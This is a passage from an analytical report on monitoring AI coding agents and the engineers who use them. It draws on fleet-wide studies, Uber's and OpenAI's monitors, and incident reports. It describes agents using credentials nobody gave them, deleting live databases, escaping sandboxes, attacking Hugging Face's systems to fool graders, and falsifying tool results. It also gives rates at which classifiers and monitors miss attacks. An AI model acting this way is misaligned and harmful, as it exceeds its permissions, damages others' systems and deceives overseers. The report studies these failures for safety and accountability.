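An average effect of zero can hide effects in both directions. Scientific American describes a 2020 study of truck drivers whose employers electronically monitored their working hours. The drivers were less likely to exceed the daily limit, which is meant to keep them safe, but more likely to crash, possibly because those who could no longer extend their hours hurried to finish within them.

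A firm could do the same with approval times. If Kemp learned that her manager studied them, she could leave the screen open for thirty seconds while she answered an email, then click "yes". Her record would improve, but the firm would lose a sign that its engineers weren't reading the screens.

People also care who can see the data. Wolff, Niessen and their co-authors gave 886 people descriptions of monitoring systems. According to FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), participants felt more anxious about evaluation, saw a greater invasion of privacy and accepted the system less readily when managers had access to the data. This supports keeping Kemp's manager out of the detailed log, although participants only read about the systems and did not work under them. Ravid's meta-analysis found that people who understood how their employer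 monitored them, and what it would do with the data, felt more fairly treated and more satisfied with their jobs.

### When individual feedback helps

An organisation can still show people their own records to help them learn. When the physician Kim Adcock became head of radiology at Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, he used several years of records to show each doctor how many tumours they had missed on mammograms. Even experts miss 10% to 15%, so he needed a long record to tell a poor reader from an unlucky one, just as the ticket seller would need far more than 200 sessions per engineer. The doctors could also go back to the images they had misread and work out why.

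Transport companies apply the same idea with cab cameras that save a short clip when a driver brakes hard or swerves. A supervisor then reviews the clip with the driver. The clip can show a driver that he was following too closely, which a fleet-wide average cannot. This practice is also a strong argument against hiding every name, because a supervisor has to know whom to coach.

Scientific American gives two other examples in favour of monitoring. An Australian mining company found that brainwave-tracking headbands helped cut fatigue-related accidents almost to zero. In a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelancing site Upwork, top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they were given permission, without explanation, to turn off the monitoring software. It didn't fall when they were told that the permission was a reward for good work. So the software seems to have had some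 benefit, but a short explanation was enough to maintain productivity without it.

A person can be coached by name without a disciplinary file. The ticket seller could have the gatekeeper give Kemp a private note, unseen by the manager, saying that she approves deletions in four seconds and that most of her colleagues take more than ten. It's unclear whether this would work as well as a note from someone who controls her pay. A supervisor who coaches a driver can usually dismiss him too, so a trial would have to vary the coaching and the threat of dismissal separately to tell which one changed the driving.

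### The token rankings of 2026

Engineers at software companies have recently responded quickly to being ranked by their agent data. In early 2026, several firms compared staff by how many tokens they used, believing that heavier use meant faster adoption of AI. Engineers called the result "tokenmaxxing". The fullest account is Gergely's April 2026 article *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, which relies largely on anonymous engineers and earlier press reports. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, covered Amazon's ranking in June.

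| Company | What it tracked | How staff inflated it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Tokens per person across more than 85,000 staff, with a top 250 | Ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little result | Took the ranking down after press coverage and criticism online |
| Microsoft | Tokens per person and the share of code that AI wrote | Put questions to an agent that the documentation already answered; built features to throw away | Still had it in April 2026 |
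| Salesforce | Spending per person, with an expected minimum | Built unrelated projects; aimed slightly above their colleagues' average | Removed the upper limit in some engineering groups |
| Amazon | Activity on its AI development platform | Reportedly ran agents on unnecessary tasks | Shut the ranking down |
| Shopify | Tokens per person | Its head of engineering described no inflation | Renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition |

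Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. Gergely estimates the cost at $900 million at list prices, though Meta presumably pays much less. Meta engineers blamed some outages on careless AI-generated code. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra usage all along, as training data for its own coding models.

The Microsoft engineer who described inflating the numbers was fairly new, worried about job security and didn't want to seem to use too little AI, but had no interest in topping the ranking. Semjonova (2026), in *Salesforce Is Tracking How Employees Use AI*, reports a similar fear at Salesforce, where an anonymous source said some employees were afraid to admit they needed help with AI. Salesforce told her that it has no company-wide usage rankings and uses its dashboards to find obstacles to adoption.

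Staff have some reason to suspect that employers will consider usage data in personnel decisions. Semjonova also describes a lawsuit in which 26 former Meta employees claim that the company used AI performance ratings, keystrokes and activity data to choose whom to lay off. Meta denies this and says that people made the decisions. No court had decided the case when she wrote.

These accounts are about usage, and nobody in them measured whether engineers reported fewer incidents. But they show how rankings can distort safety statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 incidents in 100,000 sessions, and its engineers then add 50,000 pointless sessions that cause no incidents. The incident rate falls by a third, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500, though the firm is no safer. To correct the rate, an analyst would have to find and remove the pointless sessions, and engineers who want to look productive will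 try to make them hard to spot.

Shopify got more out of its data by having its head of engineering ask the heaviest users what they are doing. The company also automatically cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day, and the person can restore it if the jump was deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's own infrastructure. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, a research programme on software teams, Conaway (2026) calls individual scores harmful and company-wide totals meaningless, and suggests measuring token use by team, application or purpose. Measuring by application is probably the most useful for a safety analyst, since it would show an access token with too many permissions.

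### Whose mistake was the deletion?

The nurses and auditors in these studies were reporting what people had done. When an agent is involved, Kemp might see the deletion as her own mistake, a colleague's, or a fault in a tool. In the auditors' experiment, the office climate mattered or not depending on whether the mistake was the auditor's own or a colleague's. People are slow to inform on a colleague partly because it seems disloyal. Few engineers owe an agent any loyalty, but reporting the agent also means reporting whoever approved its action.

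A researcher could adapt the experiment fairly cheaply by having engineers read a trace like Kemp's and say what they would report and to whom. The researcher would vary whether a manager could open the log, whether a colleague had left the token in the file, and whether the approval screen had shown the server's name. The experiment would still measure only what people say they would do, and participants would still be tempted to sound honest.

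Agent logs allow a better test because they can supply the count of errors that Edmondson lacked. The ticket seller can search its telemetry for every deletion on a live database and check how many an engineer had reported before anyone asked. A larger firm could promise half its teams, chosen at random, that managers would never see traces that name individuals, then compare the share of known incidents that each half reported.

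The firm would have to be very large. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires about 390 incidents in each half of the comparison. At the incident rate assumed earlier, that means around 3,900 operators with 200 sessions each, and more in practice because members of the same team influence each other. Several firms could pool their results, but each would have to leave half of its engineers without the promise until the trial ended.

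## Fleet-wide analysis of deployed AI agents

AI providers and some large deployers already analyse agent records at the scale such a trial would need. They have mostly used the data to study how people work with agents and to catch leaks and attacks. Their published reports show how much analysts can learn without names, and when they go back to using names.

### How Clio summarises a million conversations

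Anthropic based its later studies of agents on Clio, a system for studying conversations with an AI assistant. AI models read the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The published results left out business customers, so they would not have included Kemp's session, but it is still a useful example of how the steps work.

| Step | What the system does | What would be left of Kemp's session |
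|---|---|---|
| Extract | A model notes features of each conversation, such as topic and language, and omits private details | "Clear old records from a test database and load sample data" |
| Cluster | Software turns each topic into numbers that reflect its meaning and groups the ones that lie close together | One of many similar requests |
| Drop small groups | The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations | It stays, because the request is common |
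| Summarise | A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description without private details | "Maintain and populate test databases" |
| Review | A model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private | It stays, because the description names nobody |
| Arrange | The system sorts the groups into broader categories that analysts can browse | Filed under "Manage databases" |

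The first step would remove Kemp's name, but it would likely hide the incident too. Her instruction and the agent's last message both described the bookings as test data, so a summary of the task probably would as well, and the analyst would see a routine chore. To catch the deletion, somebody would have to add a question to the first step, such as whether the agent used a credential that nobody had given it.

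Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million random conversations from Anthropic's free and Pro plans. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. To test its accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. They defined private information broadly enough to include anything that identifies a 15-person business.

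Anthropic ran these tests itself. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several safeguards could fail together, which is plausible because three of the four rely on a model's judgement. A model that fails to flag a project's nickname as identifying could miss it every time. The fourth, a minimum group size, doesn't have this weakness. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that Clio would drop. Clio also sets a minimum number of accounts, because a 50-chat minimum would protect nobody if one person could write 49 of the chats.

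Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules, and for this it switches off the minimum group size and the final review. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a result back to an account. Anthropic used this process to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke a rule. Staff investigated the accounts before removing them, and Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

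That seems a fair way to deal with spammers, but it means Clio's privacy protections depend on settings that the data holder can change. An employer with similar software could switch from studying its approval screens to studying its engineers.

Clio also revealed false alarms in Anthropic's other safety software. Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups of conversations that the existing classifiers (models that sort content into categories) often flagged but a second model rated harmless. These included job applications, combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and programming questions that touched on security. An engineer who works on network security could be flagged repeatedly just for doing her job, and she would look suspicious if her record were reviewed alone. The pooled records show that the classifier is at fault.

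### From conversations to agents

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic applied a similar method to agents, using two data sources because each had a gap. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. These calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link them into sessions. The second was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but only for one product, which people mostly use for software engineering.

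Anthropic used a model to assess each API call in context. It estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, looked irreversible. Anthropic could see what had led up to a call but not what the agent did afterwards. If Kemp's record stopped at the call in line 5, it would not show that the server was live, because that appeared only in the result.

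Several of the riskiest groups of calls seemed to be security tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether its models' financial trades were real or simulated. Anthropic also found that the model tended to overreport human involvement, so the 73% is an upper limit. Privacy restrictions prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data to correct such errors, but they checked the method against internal data where they could.

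In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic thinks people move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Either way, a manager who judged engineers by how many steps they approved by hand would probably rank beginners above experienced users.

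In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to ask for missing credentials or access. Kemp's agent should have stopped to ask at line 3. The study has no matching figure for agents that went looking for a credential and kept going, because it classified reasons for stopping.

Anthropic used the findings to argue against laws that would require a human to approve every action. It did not announce a product change at that point.

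In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used records of about 400,000 sessions to rate the roughly 235,000 people who ran them. A model graded each person's apparent expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. Novices achieved a verified success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above.

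Anthropic published only group averages and had fewer than two sessions per person, far too few to judge anybody. The ticket seller has hundreds of sessions per engineer and knows the engineers' names. If it asked a model the same questions about those sessions, it would have an automated staff appraisal. The appraisal would be a bad one because the ratings apply to a task, so a senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language would be classed as a beginner. A firm that averaged these scores would penalise engineers for taking on unfamiliar work.

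The model also inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary. Removing the user's name does not remove these clues.

### Whether four seconds was normal

The best fleet-wide evidence about Kemp's approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. For this reason, Anthropic also ran an experiment.

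A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

This is close to Reason's substitution test, and the result favours Kemp, because 86% of people in a similar position also clicked "yes". Unlike her, the testers were working in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. But the text of their command showed the danger, while Kemp's didn't name the server.

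Anthropic responded by changing the software rather than telling users to pay closer attention. From 14 August, new sessions on most of its individual and small-team plans ran by default in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Large companies and API customers still had to opt in. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands Anthropic had shown the testers. This is the clearest case here of fleet-wide analysis leading to a fix for most users, because Anthropic could justify the change without identifying a careless user. Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since it says that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

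Its evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic took sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade the harm from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

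These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or total sessions for either mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the software flagged 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones. There would then be about six serious cases with manual approval and seven in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse. People also choose their mode, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so accidents on live systems would be more common in manual sessions even if the mode made no difference.

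Two outside companies tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and withheld some of them from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to mislead agents with hidden instructions and failed in all 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic arranged both tests and published the results itself. Both tests covered attacks, not accidents like Kemp's. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison agrees that people stop paying attention to approval screens but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

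This evidence also doesn't show how many of the classifier's blocks are false alarms. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row it returns to manual approval. Gusto, a customer, reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that auto mode is useful, but somebody would need to check the blocked commands to rule out that most were harmless.

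### Uber's reconstructed sessions

A deployer can see things that a provider can't, because its staff use agents from several providers on its own machines. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber monitors these agents. Once an hour, a small program on each laptop reads the files that coding agents save there. It uses them to reconstruct each session, from the employee's prompt through the agent's reasoning and tool calls to the result.

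A cheap model then screens every session, and a more capable one examines the suspicious ones. The second model can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and Uber's own policies. Human analysts review whatever it still flags as a threat.

Uber's figures for the size of the system vary. Li and colleagues report more than 7,200 machines and 10,000 sessions a day. In slides for the same conference, also titled *ADR*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report 30,000 machines and over 200,000 sessions a day. The State of AI, a website, quotes Uber's chief technology officer as saying more than 50,000. Part of the difference is growth, since the 10,000 dates from October 2025 and the 200,000 from 2026. The slides also count Linux development machines, while the paper covers only MacBooks. Uber hasn't published how many agent sessions the system misses, so these figures don't show what share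 of activity it covers.

Analysts judged 49% of the alerts to be false, 17% to be real but harmless, and 34% to be genuine problems. Most of the real but harmless alerts came from Uber's own security testers. The system had raised no false alarms in a laboratory test of 260 harmless tasks, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1%, or roughly 115 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions. Li and colleagues add that the test was not meant to reproduce the mix of sessions at Uber, and that many false alarms were cautious referrals of complicated but innocent work.

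An alert is poor evidence against the employee whose session triggered it, because two in three alerts revealed no wrongdoing and the most common real problem was a password or other credential accidentally leaked outside the company.

Uber's software redacts secrets such as passwords where it can. The company keeps the records for 13 months, and only security staff can open them. Li and colleagues don't mention removing employees' names, and the security team would often need them to tell whose credential had leaked.

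The access rule should keep line managers out of the records, but it does not limit how the records are used. Li and colleagues do not say whether the security team, which learns a lot about people's conduct, may pass its findings to managers or human resources. Under the heading "Human accountability", Hu and colleagues report that many people consistently run agents with approvals switched off, and that others approve more than 50 actions in a session. They also found that a significant number of sessions were for personal use, including "side hustles", and recommend monitoring these sessions without blocking them by default.

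Hu and colleagues attribute the mass approvals to fatigue and ask for automatic guardrails, as a just culture would. But a new head of security could use the same records to choose people to discipline, and neither the paper nor the slides contain a rule against it.

Efforts to reduce false alarms could make the records even more personal. Li and colleagues think the system needs to model "user personas" to distinguish a security tester from an attacker. A label for the person's role might be enough. A profile of how each employee normally behaves would be more accurate, but it would also be more useful to a manager who wanted to dismiss someone.

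Uber's system found hundreds of exposed credentials in 26 categories, and the security team asked the teams that owned them to replace them. Many of the credentials had already left the company by then, so Uber added a check that blocks prompts containing credentials before the agent receives them. Blocking a prompt prevents a leak and spares the employee an incident. Of the 212 credentials the check flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%, but that figure doesn't measure how many credentials the check missed.

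Uber's slides also describe a case much like Kemp's. An agent failed to log in because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the user to log in again, but it exposed credentials, found more keys and started exploring other machines. Hu and colleagues list this as an open problem with agents and don't blame the user, but they don't say how often it happens.

Uber's open-source release of *ADR* lets outsiders rerun the laboratory test and inspect the program that collects the records. It leaves out the production data and the check that blocks credentials, so readers can't verify the 49% and 97.2% figures.

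### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a July post from OpenAI, describes how the company monitors an agent used by its own staff, but gives far fewer figures. The model was built to work unattended for very long periods and had only limited internal use. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub.

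After incidents like this one, OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that examines entire sessions. A check on individual actions can miss a plan whose steps each look acceptable. If the monitor detects a possible boundary violation, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue.

OpenAI does not report what share of sessions the monitor covers, how many alerts it raised or what proportion were false. It says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It tested the monitor by replaying "a small set" of past situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill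 every process it had permission to kill in its part of the system, and only a timeout prevented it. An aviation safety office would record that as a near miss and investigate why only luck had prevented it.

The operator is the first to review an alert. This helps someone in Kemp's position, who learns about the problem before her manager does and can explain it. But she would also be deciding whether to override a warning about a job she wanted finished, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. OpenAI does not say whether anyone else reviews the alerts, whether it records overrides, or whether those records could affect an employee. Its account of the failures covers the model and the safeguards and does not mention the staff who set the tasks.

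METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has made the broadest outside assessment of agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR also studied how the companies monitored these models, and concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge). The assessment period ended on 16 March, four months before OpenAI's post, so the assessment doesn't confirm what OpenAI says about its model since then.

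### Gaps in the coverage

Providers may find it hardest to study the customers with the most to lose. Anthropic's first Clio results excluded business accounts, and even its safety investigations leave out certain organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. Its comparison of approval methods used only accounts that had opted in. If a provider can study 60% of its sessions and finds one incident per 1,000, but the other 40% involve more live databases and have three per 1,000, the true rate is 1.8 per 1,000, almost double the rate the provider measures.

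Agents that run outside the provider's service don't appear in its records. A deployer can follow its staff across several products, as Uber does, but its engineers must first learn to read each product's files. Hu and colleagues report that new tools arrive constantly, each with its own format. Both the provider's study of business customers and the employer's sensor would miss an engineer's private account on her own laptop. People and agents may also evade monitoring deliberately, so a record with no incidents doesn't prove that none occurred.

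These methods can also miss events that are both rare and unexpected. A classifier finds only the kinds of events that someone has specified in advance. Clio can reveal patterns that nobody anticipated, but only if they recur, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single extreme case. Both would probably miss the first agent to delete a live database in a new way. OpenAI noticed its model's new failures because it limited access and watched closely, which is much harder with 200,000 sessions a day.

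Finding a pattern doesn't establish its cause, either. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, uses models to investigate failures in the company's service. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), he calls them superhuman at reading logs but says they still struggle to tell causation from correlation. A model might well find that deletions tend to follow expired passwords, but the ticket seller would still need an engineer to work out whether the expired passwords caused the deletions or whether project neglect caused both.

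None of these systems records why a person approved a command. People who interrupt an agent often explain why in their next message, so Anthropic could sort their reasons. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Someone who approves a command just clicks. The ticket seller could ask for a one-line reason for one in fifty approvals, chosen at random. Engineers would answer more honestly if they knew that "I didn't read it" would go to the people who design the approval screen and not to Kemp's manager.

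## Case reports of AI agent incidents and who was blamed

Published accounts of single incidents could fill in some of what fleet-wide analysis leaves out, because a reporter or an investigator can ask why somebody clicked "yes", but so far they rarely have. Most accounts come from the company whose agent did the damage, the company that suffered it, or employees who talked anonymously to a journalist, all of whom care who gets blamed.

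The cases that reach the public are also the dramatic ones. Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year, 900 through excessive permissions and 100 by escaping from a test environment, and the press covers 1% of the permission problems and 20% of the escapes. Readers will see nine stories about permissions and twenty about escapes, though escapes are only a ninth as common. The five cases here therefore don't show how often agents go wrong. They are more useful for showing what people could work out from the records and whom companies blamed in public.

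### Amazon's "user error"

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused trouble at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Amazon held the records and had already posted a postmortem for its staff. Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the article, and Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes much of it.

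| | Financial Times and its sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A "brief" and "extremely limited" interruption to one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | "User error", specifically misconfigured access controls |
| How many events | At least two | One |

Amazon and Gizmodo agree that an AI tool was involved. Amazon called this a "coincidence", saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replied that although a person could have made the mistake, an agent made it in this case.

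Even if Amazon's account is correct, "user error" is vague about who was at fault. Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that changes normally need two people's approval, and that the agent worked with its operator's permissions. The user at fault could be the engineer who ran Kiro, or whoever gave that engineer too much access. Their counterparts in the ticket seller's case would be Ruth Kemp and Dan Abbott. Somebody also decided that an agent should inherit all its operator's permissions, which is a design choice and hardly a user's error.

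Amazon says it then added "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, argues that nobody makes such a change unless the existing guardrails have failed. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't clear the engineer of blame, because a second reviewer also catches carelessness. The change does suggest that Amazon didn't want to rely on its engineers being more careful next time.

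Both sides had motives. Amazon sells Kiro, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a target of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption. An engineer under that pressure isn't entirely free to decide whether to use the agent. The Financial Times' sources included employees who doubted the company's push to use AI.

Amazon named nobody, but colleagues who had read the postmortem could probably tell whom the company meant when it publicly said a user was the cause. Amazon describes its "Correction of Error" reviews as a way to learn from incidents. A blameless internal review loses some of its value if the press office publicly assigns blame.

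In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that its systems had let an engineering team's error do more damage than it should have. This wording is better because it covers both the mistake and the design that magnified it.

### PocketOS and the agent's confession

The PocketOS case, from April 2026, closely resembles Kemp's session. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during a routine task. It searched local files, found a token with broad powers, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and the recent backups.

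The firm's founder, Jer Crane, made this public in a post that the AI Incident Database records, blaming the "systemic failures" of his AI and cloud suppliers. His complaint against Railway was reasonable, because Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Railway has since delayed deletions, which protects every customer, including those who leave tokens in files.

But Crane's own firm had left this token there. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the firm hadn't realised how much access the token gave. Crane had to answer to his customers, so he had reason to stress his suppliers' failings over his own, just as Amazon had reason to stress the user's. The early reports made the loss sound permanent, although Railway later recovered the data.

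Crane announced in his post that the agent had "Confessed in Writing". He shared its explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. This explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The Verge also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself.

A language model writes such an explanation after the event, mostly from the session text and the question it has just received. If that text contains a rule against deleting things, a deletion, and then an angry owner asking why, an apology for breaking the rule is the obvious continuation, whatever led to the deletion. The confession adds nothing to the log except claims that can't be confirmed from it, such as the claim to have guessed.

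People trust a human confession partly because the person takes a risk by making it. If Kemp admits that she stopped reading approval screens, she could lose her job, so she probably isn't inventing it. This reason for trust doesn't apply to an agent, which has no job to lose.

An investigator could test a confession fairly easily. She could show the model the log of a harmless session and ask why it broke the rules. If it apologises for that too, the original apology is very weak evidence. She could also replay the task many times on a copy of the system, with and without the rule in the agent's instructions. If the agent deletes the volume equally often either way, "I broke the rule" doesn't explain the deletion, and she should look at the token.

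The agent's confession also affects how people assign blame. Readers who blame the agent, which can't object, may not ask who created the token, who stored it in the project, or why Railway kept backups on the volume they were meant to protect.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a security incident on 16 July 2026. The intruders turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had set them problems from ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do. The agents got out of their test environment, exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

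Each company held part of the record. Hugging Face rebuilt about 17,600 agent actions from its own logs, according to Steptoe, a law firm. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know they were connected to Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while following up an internal alert, it warned Hugging Face about some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. On 21 July, OpenAI published a post about a "security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026).

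METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) makes the fullest use yet of agent records to explain an incident. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

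This reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS confession because the agents wrote it as they worked, without being asked to explain themselves. In one example OpenAI published, an agent noted that its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face, and paused. It continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The order of events in the record suggests that the message made a difference.

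METR acknowledges limits to what it could establish. The transcripts were so long that it delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that people didn't catch for some time. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and in one case did not explicitly call a plainly deceptive act deceptive. To check that the records were fairly complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

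The agents had also falsified part of the record. METR found invented tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. These were small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI said that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors see something different from the transcripts METR received. METR hadn't read OpenAI's report before publishing, so it doesn't address the difference.

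The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. A company that accepts OpenAI's explanation will hide its answers better, which wouldn't have helped much if METR is right.

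There is more agreement about the conditions that led to the attack. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI had given the agents very large reasoning budgets, and its monitors for written reasoning weren't running on these tests. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the company concluded that the attack was a systemic failure of alignment and security.

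### The people in OpenAI's timeline

OpenAI's technical report also describes decisions that people made. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, other responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

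The June decision is the closest equivalent here to Kemp's "yes". Under Reason's substitution test, the question is whether other trained responders, with the same information, would have let the test run. The report doesn't give enough detail to answer, because it omits whether the on-call staff knew what the other team had seen in May and what would have happened to someone who halted an important test for a false alarm.

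*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) names no individual and treats the lapse as a weakness in how the company escalated warnings. It promises clearer rules on who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This spares a tired person on call a hard judgement. It also gives the company a written standard for judging any responder who lets a test run past 30 minutes without establishing that.

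Leaving out names only partly protects whoever gave the advice, since anyone at OpenAI who can see the on-call rota for 27 June can presumably work out who it was.

Outsiders blamed OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI's own wording varies. Its technical report says only that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post it published the same day says they "should have", which accepts a failing.

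METR's investigation doesn't settle any of this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the company's own investigation. So independent researchers examined what the agents did, but only OpenAI has described what its staff did, and it prepared its response with outside lawyers. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. METR describes the instructions in general terms and says they made clear that agents should use only the intended vulnerability.

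OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the only removals important to its conclusions are those flagged in the text. METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. This affected its choices in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. The same argument supports protecting Kemp, but here it applies to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It has some force because METR had no power to demand the transcripts. An investigator with legal powers wouldn't need to worry so much.

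### Anthropic's search of its old logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests.

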